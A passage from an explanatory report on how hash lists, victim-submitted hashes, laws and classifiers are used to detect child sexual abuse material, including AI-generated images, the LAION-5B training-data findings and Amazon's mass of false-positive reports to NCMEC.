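The IWF began grading images as exploitative in October 2025 and had graded more than 72,000 this way by the end of the year. So far it uses the category internally, but it intends to share the information with companies. The category includes lawful pictures of children who also appear in circulating abuse images. Matching those pictures could protect survivors, but it could also flag an innocent copy of a family photograph.

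### How many images the IWF finds

IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the half-year, 40% more than the 4,512 for all of 2025.

Published totals for 2025 vary. The IWF's annual data give 4,586 images, 74 more than the October figure, perhaps because the hotline later corrected its records. Some accounts use 8,029, which is the sum of those images and 3,443 videos. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels of* (2026), published in January, gave a slightly lower video count of 3,440.

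The comparison with 2025 makes the growth in images look steadier than it was. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figures and the 13 videos found in 2024 leaves nearly 7,000 images for 2024.

| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
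| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the October figures |

The number of images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose sharply in the first half of 2026. If the hotline finds as many in the second half, the year's total will be about 12,600, well above the 2024 total. IWF analysts believe some offenders switched from images to video in 2025, when several video models became freely available.

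The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The hotline found its AI material through 193 reports in 2024, averaging 36 items each, and through 491 reports in 2025, averaging 16. One large collection can therefore noticeably change a year's total, and the counts are better evidence of what the IWF has found than of how much material exists.

AI material is still a small part of the Internet Watch Foundation hotline's work. At the end of 2025, the foundation's list contained 3,224,085 hashes, and 54 member companies received it. The foundation added 317,101 hashes during the year, so the 8,029 AI items made up at most about 2.5% of the additions.

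That could change quickly, because people must assess every image. The IWF has 14 image assessors, and in 2025 it assessed 514,831 images and videos as abuse, including some it was rechecking. At that rate, it would need nearly two years to assess a million new synthetic images, and someone with a generative model could produce them much faster.

### Whether people share synthetic images repeatedly

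Suppose people upload each synthetic image *c* times to platforms that use the list, and a reviewer hashes it immediately after the first upload. Matching can then stop every upload after the first, a share of 1 − 1/*c*. That share is zero if people upload each image once, half if they upload it twice, and 90% if they upload it ten times. The real share would be lower, because reviewers need time to find and assess an image.

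Across all the images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, *c* was about two. Neither NCMEC nor the IWF has published the equivalent figure for synthetic images. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023, but it does not say how often each one reappeared.

Indirect evidence on whether people share synthetic images is mixed. On one dark-web forum, users have thanked a single maker of AI images and videos more than 3,000 times, and sellers advertise synthetic material on ordinary websites. People probably copy such popular material much as they copy photographs. But the IWF has also found subscription sites where customers generate their own images of a chosen child, and these customers may never share the results.

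Even a popular image may circulate mainly in places that do no matching, such as dark-web forums. The IWF's members could help settle the question by counting how often uploads match hashes labelled as AI-generated. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss synthetic images that analysts had recorded as photographs.

Hashes can also help police after an image has left the platforms. The IWF sends its hashes to the Child Abuse Image Database, which British police use to recognise known files. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that border officers can check a phone against the database in about 15 seconds. The scan would find a synthetic image that is already listed but miss a new one. The same limit applies to newly made photographs, as the factsheet acknowledges.

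### One photograph and fifty fakes

Suppose someone copies a girl's school photograph from social media and uses an AI tool to make 50 different abuse images of her. An analyst finds one of them and adds its hashes to the list. The table shows what would happen to later uploads.

| Upload | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy of the first fake | Match | Match |
| Resized copy of the first fake | Miss | Match |
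| Second fake, with a different pose and background | Miss | Miss |
| Original school photograph | Miss | Miss, unless the first fake closely resembles it |

If someone generates 50 fakes from one photograph of a child, analysts must find and assess each fake before hashing can stop copies of it. If people upload each one four times, hashing can stop at most 150 of the 200 uploads, because the first upload of each fake has no hash to match. If the maker then generates 50 more from the same photograph, the existing hashes will not match them.

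A higher match threshold would help only with fakes with a similar composition. The IWF reports that some creators make large sets of images of one child.

### Hashing by the person in the picture

Victims sometimes know about a fake before any analyst does, because a blackmailer may send it to them and threaten to publish it. If the victim can get the image hashed in time, matching can stop even its first public upload.

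Three services let people do this:

| Service | Who can use it | Who makes the hash | Review before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | The IWF, from an image the child sends | Yes |
| Take It Down | Anyone worried about explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18 | Software on the person's own device | No |
| StopNCII | Adults worried about intimate images of themselves | Software on the person's own device | No |

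NCMEC runs Take It Down, and the British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images). In both services, the picture stays on the person's phone or computer and only the hash goes to the participating platforms, which helps people who do not want a stranger to see the image. When a platform finds a match, it decides under its own rules whether to remove the picture.

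Because nobody reviews the image first, a user could submit the hash of a lawful picture, by mistake or to get someone else's post removed. A platform can catch this by looking at the matched upload. If it removes matches automatically, it will take down every matching copy of the lawful picture.

Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering about two files each, but NCMEC has not said how many were synthetic. The figures also don't show how many uploads the hashes blocked, which depends on the platforms that have volunteered to use them. Some evidence suggests that such matching can work on a large scale. Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had acted on 268,899 images in its Bing search engine in a trial of StopNCII's hashes, though that number also combined real and fake pictures.

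Report Remove gives a better idea of how many suspected fakes qualify for a list of illegal images. In the first half of 2026, 268 of the 420 reports involving a suspected fake contained imagery that met the legal threshold, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). That is 64%, up from 56% in 2025.

All three services require the victim to have the file. Someone who has only heard about a fake from classmates has nothing to hash. A screenshot may help, but it can differ enough from the original that their hashes don't match. If the person who made the fake generates another, the victim has to obtain that one too.

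### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US law with the same name as NCMEC's service, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal.

The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and its location. The request must also include contact details and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules, which apply to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, but not to email or internet access providers.

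The Act does not define "identical". A platform could read the word strictly, look only for files with the same cryptographic hash, and miss a resized copy. A broader reading that allowed perceptual hashes would catch that copy and serve victims better. A second fake made from the same photograph would not be an identical copy under either reading, so the victim would have to send another request. The Act also does not require platforms to share hashes, so an image that one site removes can remain on another.

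Supporters of the law often cited Elliston Berry, a Texas student who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family struggled for months to get them removed. A 48-hour removal deadline gives people in her position a new right.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that people could misuse the removal process to take down lawful posts. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted an image to challenge its removal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A small company has 48 hours to act and faces penalties only for leaving an image up, so it has good reason to remove whatever anyone complains about. The group also warned that the Act does not clearly exempt encrypted messaging services, which cannot inspect their users' messages.

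The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of image-based abuse, welcomed the new criminal offense but opposed the removal rules for similar reasons. It also feared that false complaints would take platforms' time away from real ones.

These objections are strongest for pictures of adults, where legality depends on consent, which a moderator cannot judge from the image. They matter less for sexual images of children, which companies must report once they know about them and have little reason to keep. But hashing can make a wrong decision worse, because a platform that hashes a lawful picture will keep removing copies of it.

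### Hashes of model files

One way around the problem of endless variants would be to hash the models that generate them. Offenders adapt general image models to produce abuse images, or to reproduce a particular child's likeness, and share the adapted models as files. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 such models on one dark-web forum. An earlier investigation found links to models of 128 victims.

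A company that hosts models could use cryptographic hashes to check uploads for these files. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, already computes such hashes for the large files it stores. Blocking one model could prevent more harm than blocking one image, because one model can produce any number of images.

The main shared lists do not appear to cover model files. The IWF's 3,224,085 hashes are all of images (3,049,074) or videos (175,011), and NCMEC also describes its list as covering images and videos. Some companies may exchange hashes of models privately, but neither organisation reports doing so.

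A shared list would have limits, partly because there is no established equivalent of PhotoDNA for recognising a slightly altered model. Offenders can also pass files to each other directly and run them offline, where no company can check them. According to the IWF, some newer general models can imitate a child without a specially adapted file. The list would therefore be most useful for keeping known files off public hosting sites, where newcomers might find them.

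Reviewers can look at an image and decide whether it shows abuse, but they would also need a way to judge model files, which contain numbers rather than pictures. A model's name, description or metadata may reveal its purpose. If not, someone may have to run it, which requires legal permission because the test could produce illegal images.

### The British offence

Britain already bans AI-generated abuse images, but models adapted to make them have been legal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The term covers programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

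Whether the offence applies depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. A general image model is not illegal merely because a user could misuse it, and the government says the offence is not aimed at AI developers. The offence would cover a version that an offender has trained on abuse images. This protects ordinary developers but leaves out general models that can produce abuse imagery without being adapted.

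The Act provides a defence for a person who received a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another for a person who had no reason to suspect what it was. Work to prevent or investigate crime is also exempt, and ministers can authorise organisations to test models.

Liability rules for hosting companies could make a shared hash list more useful. A company is not liable for storing a user's illegal model if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A match with a reliable list could give the company that knowledge, and therefore a strong reason to remove the file.

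The offence does not yet appear to be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marks section 72 as "prospective". But press reports such as bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) describe adapting or distributing these models as already illegal.

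Other countries have moved more slowly on models. The IWF's 2026 report found no US federal law that explicitly bans them, and the EU was still negotiating a directive that would. A separate EU ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

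## Amazon's scan of its training data

Companies can also use hash lists to keep known abuse images out of the training data for generative models. In 2025 Amazon checked billions of images and videos from the public web against such lists and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports. Its reviewers later found that only 4,376 of the reports concerned CSAM.

### The search of LAION-5B

Researchers had suspected for years that training data contained CSAM, but nobody had measured how much until 2023. That year David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web. The non-profit LAION had published it for machine-learning research. Each entry has a caption and a score that estimates how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. The dataset contains no pictures, so anyone who trains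 a model on it must download them. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed that they had used parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

Thiel avoided downloading or viewing any abuse images. He worked instead with links and hashes, and with organisations that had legal permission to look at the pictures. As he explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, the search combined several methods:

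1. He picked out entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be explicit. He sent their links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared it with known CSAM.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at the matches and weeded out mistakes.
3. He searched LAION-5B for pictures with similar content to the confirmed ones and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
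4. A classifier from Thorn examined pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and the Canadian centre checked the ones with the highest scores.
5. NCMEC supplied cryptographic hashes of known CSAM, which he compared with the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata.

The human check in the second step kept errors from multiplying. If PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a harmless picture, the third step would have returned more pictures like it. With correct matches, the third step was productive. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, searches based on 27 initial matches returned 2,773 results.

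Thiel could not check the whole dataset because the PhotoDNA service accepted about five pictures a second by default, and at that speed the scan would have taken 37 years. He examined more than 32 million entries, about half of one percent of the total, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he tried no longer worked, so he could not check some images that developers had already downloaded. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

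Thiel was cautious about how much these images had affected the models, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two without having seen any CSAM. He thought they probably still had some influence, especially where the dataset contained several copies of one picture, which could teach a model a particular victim's likeness. Removing known CSAM from training data is therefore worthwhile, but a model trained without it may still be able to produce new CSAM.

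### LAION's response

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist the day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months (LAION, 2024).

LAION had filtered the original dataset with keywords and its own image-recognition software. Thiel thought that checking the images against hash lists while assembling the dataset would have worked much better. LAION later checked them against 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre and about 3,100 from Thiel. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the 2,236 links that had matched.

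LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to CSAM. But the comparison used exact hashes, so it could find only exact copies of files already on a list. The two hotlines' lists matched at most 1,147 of the links, and the other 1,089 or more matched only because Thiel had found them by other methods. Some of those may have been suspected images that turned out to be lawful. Even so, the large share missing from the hotlines' lists suggests that LAION and Thiel both failed to find other abuse images.

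Removing the links created another problem, because anyone who compared the old and new versions could have used the difference as a directory of abuse images. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that had high scores for explicit content and suspicious captions, which hid the illegal links among a much larger number of lawful ones.

Cleaning LAION-5B does not change models already trained on it. Thiel wanted companies to withdraw those too, and in August 2024 Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which more than 250 academic works had cited or used, directly or through a classifier trained on it.

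### What Amazon reported

In April 2024 Amazon signed the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse, a set of commitments that Thorn helped to organise. The same year Amazon opened a separate CyberTipline account for CSAM found in its AI work. It filed 30,759 reports through the account in 2024 and about 36 times as many in 2025.

Amazon's software hashed images and videos from the public web and compared the hashes with a database of known CSAM. Amazon removed any matches before training began and reported them to NCMEC without anyone reviewing them first. "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," a spokesperson told Bloomberg, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*.

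NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because Amazon did not include the file, its hash, or the source of the picture. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or any associated user.

Unlike a scan of a social network, a scan of web data may involve no user account to report. The most useful detail is the web address, which NCMEC can use to ask the host to remove the picture. Thiel had no user information for LAION-5B either, but he gave the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre. Work to remove the images was under way when the Stanford Internet Observatory announced his findings in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

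Google and OpenAI also found possible CSAM in their training data and reported it. A senior NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies had together made "a handful of reports", but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted more than 12,000, not including Amazon's. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the other companies' AI-related reports had included details NCMEC could pass on to police.

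In a letter to the Senate on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its reviewers had found that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports concerned CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives.

### Why so many matches were wrong

The scan flagged 1,098,047 items, of which 4,376 were CSAM, a precision of about 0.4%.

Precision depends on three quantities. Prevalence (*p*) is the share of scanned items that are known CSAM. The detection rate (*d*) is the share of those items that the software flags, and the false-positive rate (*f*) is the share of innocent items that it flags. Then:

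precision = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of scanned items that were correctly flagged, and the bottom line is the share that were flagged at all. CSAM is so rare here, as it is in private messages, that even a tiny false-positive rate can make the bottom line much larger than the top.

Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. Suppose the number was five billion. The 4,376 correct matches would then be 0.0000875% of the total, or fewer than one item in a million. The false positives would be about 0.022% of the innocent items, or 2.2 in every 10,000. The formula gives:

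0.000000875 ÷ (0.000000875 + 0.000219) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

Software that did not flag more than 99.97% of innocent items could therefore still be wrong in more than 99% of its reports. The false-positive rate was about 5.5 in 10,000 if Amazon scanned two billion items, and about 1.1 in 10,000 if it scanned ten billion. The precision is 0.4% regardless of how many items Amazon scanned, because it comes directly from Amazon's counts.

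The LAION-5B figures suggest that such a low prevalence is normal for web data. The 1,008 confirmed images are about one in 5.8 million entries, although Thiel checked only a small part of the dataset. Most flags from a scan of similar material will be correct only if the false-positive rate is extremely low. The table assumes that Amazon scanned five billion items and would have found the same 4,376 abuse images at each false-positive rate.

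| False-positive rate | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 in 10,000 (Amazon's result) | About 1.1 million | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | 90% |

In practice a stricter threshold would also have missed some altered copies of known images, so the lower rates would have had a cost.

Amazon has not named its hashing method or said how long its list was. But even the false-positive rate of one in 50 billion that officials have quoted for PhotoDNA could produce a result like this. If that rate applied to each comparison, and the list had 12.1 million entries, like NCMEC's, about 2.4 in every 10,000 innocent items would match something, and a scan of five billion items would produce about 1.2 million false positives. If the rate instead applied to each image, the same scan would probably produce none.

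It is probably a coincidence that 1.2 million is close to Amazon's total, since Amazon chose a loose threshold and NCMEC's list includes hashes in several formats that software would not compare with each other. The calculation still shows why a company needs to know, before it scans the web, which of the two rates it is relying on.

Amazon's loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data. A developer loses very little by discarding 1.1 million innocent pictures out of five billion, while keeping an abuse image could harm the child in it again. LAION similarly dropped 65 million entries, nearly all of them presumably lawful, but it did not report them to anyone as CSAM. Amazon also used its loose threshold to decide what to report, and false reports take up the time of people trying to find abused children.

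Amazon could have kept the loose threshold for removal and had people verify the matches before reporting them, as it already did for its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. Amazon filed 1,120,171 reports across all its services that year, and 26,500 remained after the retraction. The training-data scan accounted for 98% of the reports Amazon filed but only about 17% of those it confirmed.

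### The "Generative AI" checkbox

The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the box means that a file appears to contain AI-generated content, but companies also tick it for other reasons. A ticked box may mean that a company found a new synthetic image or that a user asked a chatbot for one. Amazon ticked it for files in its training data that were suspected matches with known abuse photographs.

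In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports and OpenAI 75,000. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A day later the newspaper added that the total also included attempts to create such material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The newspaper did not mention training data in the correction. In its own blog post, NCMEC called the increase alarming and did not explain what the box could mean.

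The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg published its investigation on 29 January 2026. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which means that at least 78% of the half-year total did not. Before then, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. The bill aimed to keep CSAM out of AI models, so an accurate description of Amazon's reports would have been more relevant to it.

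On the day Bloomberg's story ran, Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* urged NCMEC to correct the public record and replace the box with more specific options. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had worked on the earlier study of the CyberTipline, had interviewed NCMEC about AI-generated CSAM in February 2025. NCMEC had therefore known for about a year that companies used the box to mean different things. She argued that the confusion misled Congress about the scale of the problem and could unfairly suggest that Amazon's models were producing abuse images.

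NCMEC replied the next day that it had begun a multi-year project to modernise its reporting system and add more detailed options, but that no form could make companies supply information they chose to leave out. A better form would have let Amazon mark its reports as training-data matches, but it would not have shown that nearly all the matches were wrong. NCMEC said it had learned about the false positives only the week before. Its analysts had neither the files nor their hashes, so they could not have discovered the problem themselves.

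Pfefferkorn's letter assumed that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports were true matches with known CSAM. In an update on 30 January she noted that many apparently were not, and Amazon's April disclosure showed that almost none were. If the first half of 2025 was typical of the year, only about 1,500 of the reports concerned CSAM of any kind. This does not affect her criticism of the checkbox, because innocent web pictures are not evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse either.

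Her other conclusion, that companies report very little AI-generated CSAM, is less secure. It relied partly on McNulty's remark that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 75,000 reports in six months. Companies also leave many synthetic images unmarked. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. The smaller figure evidently excludes Amazon's reports, which contained no files to mark. Counting ticked boxes can therefore greatly overstate the number of AI-generated images, and counting marked files greatly understates it.

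NCMEC has since changed its total for 2025. In March 2026 it announced more than 1.5 million AI-related reports, including 1.1 million from Amazon. An earlier version of NCMEC's page on generative AI gave the same figures, but the current version omits Amazon's reports and gives a total of more than 400,000. The remaining reports cover everything from prompts to altered photographs, so the new total is not a count of synthetic images either.

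AI-related reports grew 22-fold between 2024 and 2025 on the original figures, and about sixfold with the revised total. Even the sixfold figure may be based on an uneven comparison, because the 67,000 reports for 2024 could include the 30,759 that Amazon's AI account filed that year. If NCMEC counted all of those as AI-related, reports from outside Amazon grew about elevenfold. The increase is still large, but its size depends heavily on how Amazon filled in the reporting form.

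### Amazon's defence and its changes

Amazon says it acted cautiously to keep CSAM out of its models and knows of no case in which they have generated any. According to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it used a separate account for its reports on the training data so that they would not dilute the more useful ones from its other services. It also says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the new account's reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties.

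The separate account made it possible to remove the bad reports from NCMEC's totals later. But the warning was only that reports would lack detail, not that nearly all of them would be wrong. Pfefferkorn asked why neither organisation had cleared up the matter sooner, given that the account's reports had risen from an average of 84 a day to more than 2,000. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two had plenty of opportunity to discuss it.

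In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said the company lacked the data needed for an actionable report, which also turned out to be only partly true. By April, Amazon had reviewed more than a million items and given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed CSAM, though some of the pictures may have moved or disappeared by then.

By August, during the Senate inquiry into companies' reporting, Amazon had started using people to confirm matches from the public web before reporting them. The Senate Judiciary Committee says Amazon's reports now include the source address, the file and its name, and further context. Amazon says it has also added filters that have substantially reduced the false-positive rate, but it has not published the new rate or the threshold it uses.

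## Shared classifiers for images no one has seen before

Amazon's software could flag only pictures that resembled something on a list, however loose its threshold. Google estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports to the CyberTipline is already known from hashing, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. The other 10% can include newly generated pictures and photographs of abuse that police have not yet discovered, both of which classifiers are meant to find.

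### How companies train and use a classifier

Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* compares the software to a spam filter. People label many examples, and a model uses the patterns in them to judge new ones. For abuse images, the work usually goes like this:

1. An organisation with legal authority to hold CSAM collects examples and labels them. It also collects innocent pictures, ideally including many that someone could mistake for abuse, such as family photographs from the beach.
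2. Engineers train a model on part of the collection, adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible.
3. They test the model on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training.
4. A platform runs the finished model on each new upload and gets a score.
5. Moderators look at the uploads that score above a cut-off and decide what to report.

Few organisations can carry out the first step. The Internet Watch Foundation has legal permission to view and keep abuse images, and has helped technology companies train safety tools for years. In November 2024, the American nonprofit Thorn and AI company Hive released an image classifier trained partly on CyberTipline data, according to Kowatek's *Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse images* (2024).

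The labels in the training data matter as much as the images, because the classifier learns to reproduce the labellers' judgments. If labellers tend to mistake young-looking adults for children, the classifier will too. Safe Online funded Thorn to develop common labelling standards with outside experts, which should reduce differences in how organisations label images.

Setting the cut-off is like setting a match threshold. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 new pictures, of which 100 are abusive. With invented but plausible scores, the results might look like this:

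| Cut-off | Abusive images flagged | Innocent pictures flagged | Precision | Abusive images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 2,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 200 | 29% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50 |

In this example, fewer than a third of the pictures scoring 0.90 or more are abusive, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that a picture has a 90% chance of being abusive. The strictest cut-off gives moderators very little unnecessary work but misses half the abuse images.

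### The main shared tools

Google has offered its classifier, the Content Safety API, to other organisations since September 2018. iGuRu's *Google Content Safety API* (2018) described it at the time as a free service built on neural networks. Thorn sells a classifier called Safer Predict alongside its hash-matching product, Safer Match.

| | Safer Predict | Content Safety API |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Thorn's customers, which host users' content or offer generative AI | Companies and civil society groups that Google approves, and some police forces |
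| What it returns | A risk score | A priority for human review |
| Who sets the cut-off | The customer | The partner decides how far down the queue to go |
| Who decides what to report | The customer | The partner, after its own review |

The two products use classifier scores differently. According to *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection*, Thorn's customers can choose a precision level and send files that meet it for further action. Google's *Tools for partners* tells organisations to run the classifier just before manual review, so that moderators see the most suspicious files first, and requires them to review a file before acting on it. A company with few moderators can stop partway through the ranked queue when time runs out, but it will miss any abuse images further down.

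Partners can also send Google an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a file's content, instead of the picture itself.

Google's classifier is not open source, but open-source software can connect to it. ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety software, makes a moderation tool called Coop, and its *Google Content Safety API* explains how to connect Coop to the classifier. Users still need Google's approval and must review files themselves. Meta could publish PDQ because the algorithm contains no information about abuse images. A classifier trained on CSAM is harder to release safely because offenders could study it as easily as researchers.

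AI companies are a newer market for these classifiers. Thorn offers Safer Predict to check training data, the images users upload to a model and the images the model produces. On its cloud platform, Google runs a CSAM classifier on image requests to Anthropic's models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

Police also use classifiers. Google is supplying its tools to investigators in Costa Rica and Wyoming, and forecasts that the Costa Rican pilot will cut forensic analysis time by 80% to 90%. Mistakes are less dangerous here than on a platform because officers have already seized the devices, and the classifier mainly changes the order in which they review the files.

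### How accurate the tools are

Companies have published little about accuracy. *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with '99% precision'* gives a figure for Safer in its title, but precision alone is not enough to judge a classifier. In the example above, a cut-off strict enough to give 91% precision missed half the abuse images. A buyer would also need to know what share of the test images were abusive, because precision falls sharply when real cases are as rare as they were in Amazon's scan.

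The figure also dates from Safer's early years, when Flickr was among its first clients, so it doesn't show how well the software handles images from today's generators. A realistic synthetic image looks like a photograph, so a classifier trained on photographs has a reasonable chance of recognising it. But a classifier that is accurate on one kind of image is not always accurate on another, and the output of image generators changes with each new model. Neither Thorn nor Google appears to have published separate error rates for AI-generated CSAM.

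A safety protocol that Thorn wrote with the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and in model output among the unsolved technical problems, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Thorn sells a product for both kinds of detection, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Ofcom, the British regulator, is more optimistic. Its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, announced stricter rules. Large platforms will have to look for CSAM that nobody has hashed, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom dropped a similar plan for detecting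 fraud because CSAM images were the only area where it had "a high degree of confidence" in the tools.

Ofcom can separately order a company to use accredited technology to find abuse material, including in private messages. The UK government published the accuracy standards for accreditation in September, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them. The standards apply to these orders, so a platform can apparently follow the new rules on public content with an unaccredited classifier.

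Accreditation may not produce the missing independent test results. In May 2026 Ofcom chose an audit-based system and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit can check whether a developer tested its software sensibly, but the developer still chooses the pictures and runs the test.

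Independent testing would be difficult, however. Ofcom's *Annexes 11-14* explains that testers would need both illegal and harmless material, and would have to keep it up to date and reduce the risk that developers had already used it. The last condition is hard to meet because so few organisations are allowed to hold CSAM. If the same hotline supplies pictures for both training and testing, a classifier may do well partly because it has processed them before.

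### Training without abuse images

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training only on lawful pictures. One approach combines a model that detects nudity with another that estimates age. This combination detects naked children rather than abuse, so it would flag a photograph of a toddler in the bath and could miss an abuse image in which the child is clothed.

Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, call such substitutes proxy tasks. Their proxy was recognising the kind of room in a picture, which can help investigators sort files or connect cases. They trained the model only on lawful images, then tested it on a real collection of abuse images and reported promising results. This shows that useful parts of the work don't require CSAM for training. But identifying a room doesn't show whether an image contains abuse, and the researchers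 still needed real case material to test the model.

Training a classifier on any proxy instead of CSAM makes it easier for more people to develop tools and reduces the number of people who handle the images. Someone with legal access must still test the result, and testing it for synthetic images requires a collection of AI-generated CSAM as well as photographs.

### Why a score is harder to share than a hash

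If a user disputes a hash match, NCMEC can compare the upload with the listed image and see whether they are the same. A classifier's score cannot be checked against a single image, because it depends on patterns from the whole training collection. Thorn says its classifier analyses thousands of attributes of a file. A moderator can judge whether the file is abusive, but cannot look up the reason for the score.

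Classifier scores are also difficult to compare across companies. A listed hash refers to the same reviewed image at every company, even if match thresholds differ. But a score of 0.9 from Thorn does not necessarily mean the same as a high priority from Google, and retraining either model may change what its scores mean. Two Thorn customers can also treat the same score differently because each chooses its own precision level. A company told only that a file had scored highly elsewhere would therefore learn very little.

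Mistakes are also harder to correct in a classifier than in a hash list. NCMEC could remove the doubtful files that Concentrix found on its list, but a classifier has no entry to delete. Its developer can add the misjudged picture to the training data as an innocent example, but this requires keeping what may be a private photograph of somebody's child, and it does not guarantee that the next version will handle similar pictures correctly. A shared list of lawful images, like the one the Stanford researchers recommended, would stop repeated flags only for the misjudged picture itself.

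Companies can avoid some of these problems by sharing hashes of confirmed images instead of classifier scores. After a moderator confirms and reports a new image, NCMEC can add its hash to the list in the usual way, and other companies can block copies without running the same classifier. Each company still needs its own classifier to detect new images.

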